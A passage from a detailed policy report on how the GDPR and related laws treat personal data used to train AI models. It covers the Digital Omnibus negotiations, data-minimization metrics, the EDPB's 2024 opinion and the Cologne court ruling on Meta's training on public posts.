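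| Singapore: Personal Data Protection Act | Yes | Research use needs a clear public benefit and a real need for identifiable data |

A company in Singapore may not need the research exception. A separate exception lets companies use personal data without consent to improve their products or develop new ones, and the regulator confirmed in 2024 that this can include training AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The law also generally allows companies to use publicly available personal data without consent.

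For a company with users on every continent, a strict rule in one region removes only part of the user data it can train on. The GDPR still applies if a platform moves its European users' posts to a server in Singapore, but the platform can train on its Singaporean users' posts under Singapore's rules and sell the resulting model in many other countries.

### The research definition in the Digital Omnibus

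The EU may soon change its own exception. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would add the first definition of scientific research to the GDPR. The definition, given in full in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), covers "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

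A chatbot developer could plausibly claim to meet each of these conditions. Most engineering applies existing knowledge in new ways, and AI companies routinely say they aim to benefit society. The word "also" implies that profit can't be the only aim, but not that it must be secondary.

The proposal would also increase the legal advantages of being labelled research. According to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, it would confirm that reuse for research is automatically compatible with the original purpose, recognise research as a possible legitimate interest and relax the duty to inform people. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that large-scale commercial work, including AI development, could then rely on exceptions meant for science in the public interest.

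The EU's data protection authorities supported defining research but wanted a tighter definition. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, reports that the authorities asked in a joint opinion for research to follow a systematic method, be independent and produce transparent, verifiable results.

The definition then disappeared from the text that member states were negotiating in the Council of the EU. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), from February, instead put criteria in a recital, which guides the interpretation of a law but isn't itself binding. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the definition's apparent removal. Under the recital, whether a project is research would depend on its objective characteristics and not "solely on the declaration of the controller". The draft also made automatic compatibility expressly subject to the Article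 89 safeguards.

The February draft would let a controller that reuses data for research publish a general notice if informing people individually took disproportionate effort. The controller would still have to make reasonable efforts to find readily available contact details. A social network usually has an email address or a working inbox for each active user, so it would have more difficulty claiming this exemption than a hospital with thirty-year-old files.

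By June, the member states were discussing a requirement that researchers be independent. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later compromise draft, called for researchers to work autonomously and free from undue pressure. It also allowed private companies to commission research, conduct it and apply the results commercially. It's not obvious how a corporate laboratory would show independence from the company that chooses its projects, pays for its chips and decides what it may publish. The draft left the controller to assess and justify its own status, case by case.

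The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it that day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, from the privacy association IAPP, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The best indication of how the position treats research is a reaction from late November. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe welcomed the progress in the Council's position and asked for changes so that "the definition" would recognise basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. This suggests that the October text defines research again, although Science Europe could also have been referring to criteria like those in the June draft.

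The European Parliament is divided over how to define research. Wyber reports that the two members leading the work largely kept the Commission's definition in their joint June draft, then tabled opposing versions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. Other amendments would state explicitly that training and testing AI can be research, or that it can't. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), before negotiating with the Council and the Commission.

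The October position would also allow companies to rely on legitimate interest for AI development. noyb, the campaign group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, warns in *AI* (2026) that this would let companies use decades-old chats and social media posts with almost no limits. The February and June drafts stated that a company relying on legitimate interest must still comply with the GDPR's other principles, including purpose limitation. If the final law keeps this requirement, reusing old posts would still have to pass the compatibility test or qualify as research. But if noyb is right about the practical effect, companies will have little need to call their work research.

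### From research datasets to commercial models

A commercial developer doesn't have to qualify as a researcher if an organisation that does qualify can collect the data. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published a dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images from the web, many of them showing identifiable people. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of that dataset, and the start-up Stability AI, which had supplied computing power for the project, built a business on the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite the involvement of a research group at a public university in Munich as an example of companies funding public research and then commercialising the results.

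A photographer sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while assembling a dataset. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the German copyright exception for scientific research covered the copying, even though companies could also use the dataset. This was a copyright case, so it doesn't settle what counts as research under the GDPR, but it shows how a research exception can protect the organisation that assembles a dataset while another organisation benefits commercially.

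Health data are usually anonymised before being reused. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of UK Biobank, which holds medical and genetic data from half a million volunteers and shared anonymised datasets with the insurance industry. *The Observer* reported in 2023 that the recipients included firms building tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease. UK Biobank defended the access as health-related research. It relies on volunteers' consent rather than a research exception, but the legal weakness is similar. Once data no longer identify anyone, the GDPR no longer applies, including its limits on using data for purposes other than the one people gave them for.

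### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want the purpose for which data was collected to keep limiting how the data and any model trained on it are used, even after both are anonymized. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recordings of its patients' voices. The patients agreed to help improve psychiatric care. If both the recordings and the model are anonymous, the hospital could sell either one to an insurer, which could use it to assess people who call its hotline.

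Under their proposal, a developer could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data had since been anonymized. The insurer could then not use the hospital's model for risk scoring or train its own model on the recordings. Developers would also have to register a model with a supervisory authority if it had potential for high-risk reuse, whatever its original purpose.

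Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier base this argument on what they call informational power. The depression model can estimate something private about anyone whose voice has been recorded, including people who were never patients at the hospital. The GDPR does apply when the insurer analyses a particular caller, but by then the caller may have to consent or go without insurance. Individual harms are also hard to prove and often small, so few people sue. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the law should control who may hold and pass on such a model, before anyone uses it on a particular person. They also point out that the EU's AI Act doesn't count the reuse of a model for another purpose as a risk factor.

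This is mainly an argument about the power of organisations over individuals. Its effect on concentration among AI companies is less clear. The rule would stop a large company from buying models that hospitals and universities had built for public purposes. But it would burden open-weight models, because anyone who downloaded one would be bound by its restrictions. These models are one of the main ways for smaller companies to stay close to the leaders, while a large company that trains models for its own products would have less need for other people's.

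The proposal fits a depression detector much better than a general-purpose model. People wrote the web pages in a typical training set to share recipes, sell cars and argue about football, and no single purpose covers them all. The rule would exclude nearly every large language model if a regulator applied it strictly, and almost nothing if the regulator accepted "general assistance" as a purpose.

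Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer the related objection that purpose limitation is incompatible with open-ended data analysis. They reply that their version regulates the model and its later uses, so researchers can explore freely while the public has some protection against misuse of the results. They also hold that a trained model becomes riskier as public control over its possible uses shrinks. On that view, a general-purpose model is more dangerous because it has no single purpose, which is a reason to supervise it more closely. The registration duty doesn't depend on the model's first purpose, so it could apply to such a model without much difficulty.

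A regulator could then prohibit particular uses of a registered model, such as scoring insurance applicants or screening job candidates, without deciding what the model is for. That would address much of the concern about discrimination. But a list of forbidden uses does not restrict whose data a company may train on, so a platform could still train a general-purpose model on its users' old posts, as long as it kept the model out of insurance and hiring.

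## How much personal data is necessary to train a model?

A company that may lawfully train on personal data still has to limit how much it uses. Under data minimization, that limit depends on the purpose, so it is clearest when the purpose is narrow. CIPL describes a clinical research project on prostate cancer for which a pharmaceutical company wanted to process the records of every active patient at the participating medical centres. The CNIL rejected the request as disproportionate because most of those patients did not have prostate cancer. The developer of a general-purpose model could make a better case for using the same records, because any of them might help the model answer a question.

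Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, divide data minimization into three requirements. Data must be adequate, which can mean collecting more of it, for instance about underrepresented groups. Data must also be relevant, so an online shop shouldn't ask for a date of birth to recommend products. Only the third requirement, that data be limited to what is necessary, restricts quantity. Biega and colleagues add that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose, which would leave no standard for judging what data is necessary.

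### What Schrems v Meta would mean for training

In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice set an outer limit on how much personal data a company can use, in a case Max Schrems brought against Meta. Meta's tracking tools had recorded his visits to other companies' websites, including some aimed at a gay audience, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law. Facebook then showed him ads for a politician and for events aimed at gay customers. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that he had posted nothing about his politics or sexual orientation on his profile.

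In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (EUR-Lex, 2024), the Court held that data minimization bars a platform from using all the data it has on a person to target advertisements, with no time limit and no distinction between kinds of data. It considered unlimited storage for advertising disproportionate and left national courts to decide how long a platform may keep the data. In noyb's *CJEU* (2024), Schrems's lawyer predicted that Meta could now use only a small part of its data pool for advertising, even for users who consent, though the Court gave no figure.

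The judgment is about advertising, but the rule behind it applies to every purpose, so a company that put its entire archive into a training set without sorting it by age or sensitivity would have trouble defending this. The Court also held that a person's public remark about their sexual orientation doesn't allow a platform to process other data about that person's orientation. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't use someone's public post about an illness to justify training on their private messages about it.

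Two differences would help the company, though. An advertising system builds a profile of each user, and much of the Court's concern was how far such a profile intrudes on private life. Training mixes text from millions of people, and the developer usually has no interest in any one of them. The age of the data also matters less in training. A model may learn as much from a clear explanation posted in 2009 as from one posted last week, while an advertiser gains little from knowing what someone browsed in 2009.

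The company could probably also comply without losing much of its advantage. If it left out private messages, sensitive groups and the oldest posts, it would no longer be using all its data indefinitely, and it could still have far more text than a rival with no platform.

### Turning necessity into a number

The law gives no quantity, so several groups of researchers have tried to define one. Biega and colleagues tie the purpose to a measure of performance. They studied recommender systems, which predict how a user will rate films, and proposed two definitions. Let k be the number of ratings the system may see from each user, Q the quality of its predictions and λ the loss of quality the operator will tolerate.

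- Global minimization: use the smallest k for which average Q(all data) − average Q(k) ≤ λ.
- Per-user minimization: use the smallest k for which Q(all data) − Q(k) ≤ λ for every single user.

They tested these definitions on about 2,500 users of a film-rating site. The system had all the ratings from 70% of the users and only a few from each of the rest. With one common algorithm, limiting the system to 15 randomly chosen ratings from each of the remaining users raised the typical error from 0.818 to 0.828, on a scale from 0.5 to 5. That limit withheld 79% of the available ratings on average. With a single rating per user, the error rose to 0.876. But some users got much worse recommendations despite the small average increase, so an operator that had to satisfy the per-user definition could justify collecting considerably more data.

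The small average loss also depended on having full data for 70% of users. An established company can ask a new user for little data because it already has so much from others. A newcomer without that data might have to ask each user for more to reach the same quality.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, define minimization as an optimization problem. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each type of information. A second table, B, marks every cell as kept or hidden, and the aim is to keep as few cells as possible:

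minimize the number of kept cells in B, subject to J(model trained on kept cells) − J(model trained on all cells) ≤ α

J is the model's average error on the full data, and α is the largest acceptable increase in that error. The problem has two levels, because testing any choice of B requires training a model on it. An exact solution is impractical, so Ganesh and colleagues used approximate methods. On records of 11,162 bank customers, they lost only 2% in accuracy when they kept 18.75% of the data, and 5% when they kept 6.25%.

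These results suggest that much of the data was unnecessary, but they don't show which data. When Ganesh and colleagues ran the same method five times, any two of the resulting datasets shared at most about a quarter of their contents. Nearly every cell was dispensable as long as the company kept enough of the others. Most people could therefore correctly object that their own record is unnecessary, but the company couldn't discard all the records at once.

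The method also starts from the complete table, so a company would have to gather everything to find out what it didn't need. A smaller dataset isn't necessarily a private one. With images of handwritten digits, an attacker who already had the originals could match them to the reduced records almost perfectly, even after most methods had removed about 80% of the data. Adding a penalty for revealing features more than halved that risk with the same loss of accuracy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), about software that detects unusual events in video, similarly treats privacy leakage as a criterion alongside usefulness.

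### When should a developer stop collecting?

*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian et al., 2021) proposes a rule for when a company should stop collecting data. The company gathers data in batches, retrains the model on samples of different sizes and fits a curve relating performance to sample size. The curve typically has three phases: poor performance with very little data, steady improvement, and then little further improvement. The company stops collecting once the slope falls below a threshold t, meaning another piece of data would improve the model by less than t.

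In a test on ratings of local businesses, the method stopped after collecting 41% of the available data, when the true stopping point was 42%. With a simpler curve that had no separate phases, it would have stopped at 62%. The rule can work well once someone has chosen the threshold, but the result depends heavily on that choice. In a variant where an algorithm picked which ratings to request, the true stopping point was 21% of the data at the highest threshold tested. Lowering the threshold to two-fifths of that level raised the stopping point to 36%, and lowering it to one-fifth raised it to 96%.

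A language model shows the same sensitivity. In the corrected scaling law, the data term is B/D^b, where D is the number of training tokens and B and b are fitted constants. This term falls at a rate of b × B/D^(b+1) as D grows. At 15 trillion tokens, each extra trillion lowers the loss by about 0.0008. The table shows where a developer would have to stop under different thresholds, although the larger figures are far outside the range of the experiments used to fit the law.

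| Smallest gain that justifies another trillion tokens | Developer must stop at |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 trillion tokens |
| 0.001 | 12 trillion tokens |
| 0.0001 | 67 trillion tokens |
| 0.00001 | 359 trillion tokens |

Each tenfold cut in the threshold allows about 5.4 times as much text. The amount in the last row is close to the estimated 400 trillion tokens of usable public text, so a rule with that threshold would hardly restrict anyone.

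Developers have good reason to argue for a low threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra trillion tokens costs $5 million to collect and train on, and that a company earns an extra $5 million each time the loss falls by 0.001. The company would break even at a threshold of 0.001 per trillion tokens and stop at 12 trillion tokens. A company with ten times as many customers might earn $50 million from the same improvement, and could then justify using 67 trillion. If necessity depends on how much small gains are worth to the developer, the rule is loosest for the companies with the largest markets, while those who advocate minimization to limit concentration want the opposite.

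Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that a regulator could instead base the threshold on what users prefer, or set it low enough that users notice no difference. Users who care about privacy might choose a high threshold, while one low enough to go unnoticed would probably permit a lot of data collection. The GDPR doesn't specify which approach to use.

### Models trained only on permitted data

A stricter necessity test would depend on whether other data could do the same job. According to CIPL's summary of the EDPB's position, developers must compare the volume of personal data they use with less intrusive alternatives that are equally effective. Evidence from models trained without contested data is therefore relevant, although disputes over that data have mostly been about copyright.

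Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested whether models perform worse when developers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. They took a large educational web dataset and removed every site that had opted out by January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one. The model trained on the reduced dataset averaged 42.8 on ten general tests, against 42.5 for the other. Its lead came entirely from one two-choice test on which both models were close to guessing. On the other nine, it was only about 0.3 points behind.

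Removing another 1,158 news publishers barely changed the average, probably because other sites republish the same facts. The losses were in specialised areas. Without the major medical publishers, the model did worse on medical knowledge, and it was also weaker on information from tables and lists.

Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, is a much larger test. When a site's owner opts out, the developers also drop copies of the site from earlier crawls. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025) reports that this removed more text in English than in other languages. The developers also remove personal identifiers from the text and train with Goldfish loss, which skips a random subset of tokens so that the model can't learn whole passages word for word.

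*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the second generation of Apertus, released in October 2026, with other models before post-training. OLMo 3 also has public training data, while the developers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 published only the parameters.

| Average score, % | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 66.6 | 61.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
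| Factual knowledge | 43.5 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 53.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 | 71.9 |
| Multilingual | 49.5 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 |

Apertus is competitive with OLMo and the older Llama model but far behind Qwen in knowledge and reasoning. The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 58.3 on reasoning, mathematics and code, while a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 82.8.

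That gap cannot all be attributed to the data rules, because the models also differ in training methods and in how much their developers spent. Apertus's own progress suggests that other factors matter a lot. Under the same restrictions, the small model's average score for reasoning, mathematics and code rose from 34.0 in the first generation to 53.1 in the second. Mathematics and code, which contain little personal data, made up about 15% of the text in the early stages of the second generation's training and about 41% in the later stage.

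Some of the restrictions are also mild. The Apertus opt-out rule excluded about 2% of one collection of images and web pages, while a rule that admitted only sites whose crawling instructions were on record would have excluded about 96%. A privacy law that required prior permission could similarly hurt developers much more than these experiments suggest.

The Common Pile applies the permission-first approach to copyright, with eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that two models of 7 billion parameters, trained on one and two trillion tokens, performed comparably to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. This is encouraging about the quality of the text, but the comparison leaves out the main drawback of a licensing rule, which is having less text to train on. The first Apertus models, by comparison,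 were trained on 15 trillion tokens.

None of these experiments compares a model trained with personal data to one trained without it. Only a newspaper's owner can block crawlers, even though its articles contain other people's personal data. An openly licensed biography of a living person is free to copy but full of personal data. The experiments do show that developers can build a capable model without a platform's private archive, which makes it harder to claim that every useful model needs one. A company could still reply that its own model needs the archive for a more demanding purpose, such as understanding how teenagers write to each other in Greek.

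### Using less personal data, or revealing less of it

Developers can reduce the personal data in a training set before training. Filtering can remove whole sources, such as health forums, or details such as phone numbers. Deduplication removes repeated copies, which models are especially likely to memorise. These steps often do little harm to a model's performance, and *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović et al., 2025), a survey of minimization techniques, notes that careful minimization can even improve it. The survey also warns that many studies focus on obvious identifiers and overlook less obvious data that the law still covers. For example, a post that describes the only vet in a small village can still identify that person after their email address is deleted.

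Pseudonymization replaces names with codes. A model can still learn grammar and reasoning from the text, but not facts about named people, including politicians users may reasonably ask about. The text usually remains personal data for a company that can reverse the codes.

Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that a trained model would be almost the same if any one example had been missing from its training data. To achieve this, the developer caps the influence of each example during training and adds random noise. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a less accurate model. With a larger dataset, the same guarantee reduces accuracy less because the noise is spread over more examples, so companies with many users can adopt the method more easily. The company still collects and holds the original data, and Staab and colleagues point out that the standard version protects against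 people who have access to the finished model but assumes that everyone who handled the data earlier is trustworthy.

Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only updates to the model. CIPL recommends it where possible, and the CNIL considers it promising but warns that it is immature and has high computing costs. It could protect users well without limiting the concentration of AI capability, since a company with a billion users' devices would still learn from all of those users without holding their files.

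### "Necessary" or merely useful?

CIPL, funded by Hunton and more than 85 member companies, argues that large volumes of personal data are acceptable if each data point serves a legitimate and necessary purpose. It proposes a five-step test in which a company defines its purpose and how to measure success, considers less intrusive alternatives, shows that it needs the chosen amount of data, limits how long it keeps the data, and reviews the decision over time. The third step includes asking whether returns flatten as the dataset grows, much as Shanmugam and colleagues do.

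CIPL has some support from regulators. The CNIL accepts that training can require a large amount of data, provided the developer estimates the quantity and selects and cleans the data. The German authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein say that large datasets can be essential for preventing biased results. That argument is strong for a hiring tool that works badly for a minority, but it justifies adding data about that minority rather than about everyone.

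CIPL's argument is weakest on data whose value is still unknown. CIPL accepts that data must be essential and "not merely useful", and that the law prevents "just in case" processing. But it also wants flexibility because data that seem unnecessary may later prove essential. If that possibility were enough to justify keeping data, a company could keep almost anything, and the British regulator's ban on collecting data on the off-chance would have little effect.

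Critics also dispute that more data makes better models. In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025), Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, argued that developers who don't curate their data end up training on conspiracy theories and inaccurate posts. Jennifer King of Stanford University compared a Meta AI tool trained on Facebook and Instagram posts to "a caffeine-addled teenager". These are good arguments against indiscriminate collection, but a platform could respond by training only on its best posts, which are also personal data. King also expects conversations with chatbots to become more valuable, which would give companies more reason to call them necessary.

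The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply, so a regulator could ask for experiments showing that personal data is necessary rather than rely on a developer's assurances. The Apertus developers already run a suitable experiment. Before adding a source of text, they train a small model, replace 30% of the data in its final stage with the new source and check whether the results improve. A regulator could require the same comparison for friends-only posts or chat logs, with the best available non-personal text as the alternative. This would also give outsiders public measurements of how much such data improves a model, which they now lack.

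## How does legitimate interest allow training without consent?

A company that minimizes its training data can still break the law, because the GDPR also requires a legal ground for any processing of personal data. Consent is one of the six grounds in Article 6, but AI developers rarely use it for large training runs. A developer that scrapes the web has no way to ask millions of strangers, and a platform that asks its users loses the data of everyone who refuses or doesn't answer.

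Most developers rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for the interests of the controller or someone else, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. In practice, this means that users who do nothing have their data included in training, whereas a consent requirement would keep it out.

### Interest, necessity and balancing

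Courts and regulators apply Article 6(1)(f) in three steps. They first ask whether the company has a lawful interest that it can state clearly and that is real rather than speculative. This requirement is easy to satisfy. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, and held that a commercial interest can qualify as long as it isn't against the law.

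The processing must also be necessary for that interest. It isn't necessary if the company could pursue that interest just as effectively while intruding less on people's privacy. This test is similar to data minimization, and an ambitious goal weakens both in the same way.

The balancing step is the hardest to predict. The company weighs its interest against the effects on the people whose data it uses, considering how sensitive the data are, what those people could reasonably expect and whether any of them are children. As with the compatibility test, the company makes the first assessment itself and the factors have no fixed weights, so two regulators could reach opposite results from the same facts without either making an obvious mistake.

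Anyone whose data a company processes on the basis of legitimate interest can object under Article 21, but they have to give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds that override those reasons. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional.

The right to object is much more useful before training than after it, because a finished model is hard to correct. People can only object if they know about the training, and a platform's users are more likely to know than someone whose old forum posts a start-up has scraped.

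### What Europe's regulators decided about AI models

The EDPB applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board answered three questions: when a model counts as anonymous, whether developers can rely on legitimate interest, and what happens to a model trained unlawfully.

The question about anonymity matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. A few months earlier, Hamburg's regulator had argued that large language models store no personal data at all, because they contain fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them rather than records about people. The EDPB didn't accept this as a general rule. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two probabilities are both insignificant:

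- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to cover all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A developer can support a claim of anonymity by showing that it filtered its sources, used techniques such as differential privacy and tested the finished model against known attacks. If its documents don't establish the claim, the regulator can treat that as a failure of accountability. A model built to provide information about people in its training data, or to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

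This standard is hard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet, because users expect it to answer questions about who wrote a book or who leads a political party. A small model that sorts photographs of cracked pipes could meet the standard fairly easily.

The EDPB said that developers can rely on legitimate interest both to build models and to deploy them, if they pass all three steps. Its examples of acceptable interests include detecting fraud and developing a conversational agent to assist users. It said regulators should assess necessity by looking at how much personal data the developer uses and whether the developer could reach the same goal without any.

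Most of the detail concerns balancing. Whether people could expect the training depends on factors such as whether the data were public, where the data came from, people's relationship with the company and whether they knew the data were online. A sentence in a privacy policy isn't necessarily enough to create that expectation. Developers can improve their position with safeguards such as waiting between collecting the data and training on them, letting people object without giving a reason and respecting websites' instructions to crawlers. These safeguards count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

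Whether a model trained unlawfully can be deployed lawfully depends on who deploys it and whether it still contains personal data. If it does, and the developer deploys it, regulators have to judge case by case whether the original breach makes the deployment unlawful too. If a different company deploys it, that company should check how the developer obtained the data and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. It should check more thoroughly where the risks to people are higher.

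If a developer breaches the GDPR while training a model but makes the model anonymous before deploying it, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the breach doesn't affect that operation. Regulators can still fine the developer for the training, or order it to erase the dataset or even the model where that is proportionate. Without such an order, though, the developer could keep whatever lead the data gave it. The EDPB's standard for anonymity therefore matters for concentration as well as privacy, because a lax standard would make this strategy easy.

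The opinion left out several subjects, including special category data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing this data unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. A developer could pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test and still break the law because its dataset mentions people's illnesses or religions.

### Meta's public posts in the Cologne court

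Five months after the opinion, a German court applied the test to one of the largest collections of first-party data in the world. Meta had announced in April 2025 that it would train its AI on public content from adults' Facebook and Instagram accounts in the EU, starting on 27 May. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

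Meta had adopted safeguards that followed the EDPB's suggestions fairly closely. It left out private messages and minors' accounts. It told users about the plan in its apps and by email, and let them object through a form without having to give convincing reasons. Users could also keep their posts out by making them non-public. Before training, Meta removed direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses.

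The court found that training AI was a legitimate purpose. On necessity, it accepted that training needs very large amounts of data, that no company could reliably and completely anonymise so much material, and that Meta had no less intrusive method that would work as well. This reasoning on necessity is rather thin, because developers had already built capable models without Meta's archive. The conclusion seems to depend on defining the purpose as building the model Meta wanted, one that reflected how Europeans write and live, rather than a capable model in general.

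Balancing the interests was more difficult. The court accepted that the dataset would contain information about children and other third parties who appear in adults' posts, and that people who posted before Meta first announced its plans in 2024 could not have expected AI training. It still ruled for Meta, because search engines could already find the posts, users had received notice and could opt out, and removing identifiers reduced the harm.

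This reasoning relies heavily on the opt-out. A user who knew about the plan could opt out fairly easily. Opting out was much harder for someone who had left Facebook in 2015 without deleting the account, or whose cousin had posted about their divorce. The opt-out also did little to reduce the archive's value to Meta, since the users who remain supply much the same information as those who leave.

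Special category data was the hardest legal issue. Where users had written publicly about their own health or beliefs, the court applied the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. That exception doesn't cover what users write about others. In those cases, the court held that the ban on processing such data applies only once the person affected asks the company to remove it. The court took this idea from a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that search engines don't have to check every page in advance for sensitive content.

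A practical argument for this is that hardly anyone could train a language model in Europe if one sentence about a neighbour's illness made a whole dataset unlawful. However, the Court of Justice had said in a 2023 case about Meta's advertising that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. The request procedure also suits search engines better, because people can search for their own name and see the result, but they can't inspect a training set.

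A later judgment makes the Cologne approach look less secure. In December 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, rather than wait for a complaint. The ruling doesn't settle the matter for AI, because publishing an advertisement exposes a person more directly than training on it does. But it suggests that the Court is reluctant to let companies leave the checking to victims.

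The Cologne ruling is final as an interim decision, but it is limited in other ways. The judges made only a summary assessment, as is usual in urgent cases, and didn't refer any question to the Court of Justice. Other courts are free to disagree. The ruling also covers only public posts, so it gives no direct support for training on friends-only posts or messages. (The judges separately found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms.)

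In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application against Meta from a Dutch foundation because the case was not urgent enough for interim relief. The court didn't decide whether the training was lawful.

### The Digital Omnibus, from Article 88c to Article 88bis

The European Commission tried to remove this uncertainty in its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) describes the article's non-exhaustive list of safeguards, which includes greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. The Commission also proposed a new exception to the prohibition on processing special category data, which would apply when a developer doesn't aim to process such data but some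 remains in the dataset.

According to the Brussels news service Agence Europe (2026), the EU's data protection authorities favoured the legitimate interest provision in their February 2026 joint opinion, as long as it included safeguards.

The member states were less keen, and several still had reservations about the AI provisions in late February. A compromise text of 15 April rejected Article 88c outright. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the rejection lasted about five months.

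Even the spring drafts left some room for training without consent. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article critical of the Council, said in June that much of the Commission's reform had moved into non-binding recitals. A recital in the Council of the EU's June draft stated that AI development "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", where appropriate, unless people's rights override it or another law requires consent. The EDPB had already said roughly the same in 2024, so the spring drafts differed little from existing law in practice.

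The exception for special category data remained throughout, but the Council narrowed it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a May draft excluded data collected through users' prompts from the exception. The June draft excluded sensitive data that people provide to an AI system while using it. If the final law keeps this exclusion, it could seriously hinder training on chat logs, because users often discuss their health and marriages in them.

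The Council was due to agree its position at the end of June, but postponed the decision. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a Czech industry association, reports that Germany led a group of eight countries asking for more time. Ireland then took over the Council's rotating presidency, and industry pressed for the article to be restored. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by a Hungarian digital industry association in September, argued that a recital doesn't give businesses the certainty they need and that national regulators might interpret it differently.

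A leaked Irish draft described in noyb's *KI* (2026) had restored the provision by 21 September, renumbered as Article 88bis. Some Council members disliked it. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to go on justifying any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special rule for AI would conflict with the GDPR, which is supposed to be technologically neutral. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted the Omnibus to change more, and Germany pressed hardest for this.

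Ambassadors discussed the text on 7 October but did not adopt it (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). They agreed on a revised version on 21 October, after negotiators strengthened trade secret protection in a different part of the package.

KIberblick summarises Article 88bis as allowing companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. The exception for special category data covers only data that are in the dataset incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

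This would give developers a firmer answer to the problem that the Cologne court solved by analogy with search engines. It would also demand more of them, because they couldn't just wait for requests. The June draft expected developers to filter out sensitive data during collection, document their assessment and monitor whether their measures worked.

The October text seems to give people a weaker right to object than the Commission's original. Article 88c of the original made that right unconditional, while Article 88bis of the October text refers to Article 21, which lets a company refuse in some cases. noyb also points out that Article 21 and the general duty to take appropriate measures would apply even if Article 88bis didn't mention them, so mentioning them adds no protection.

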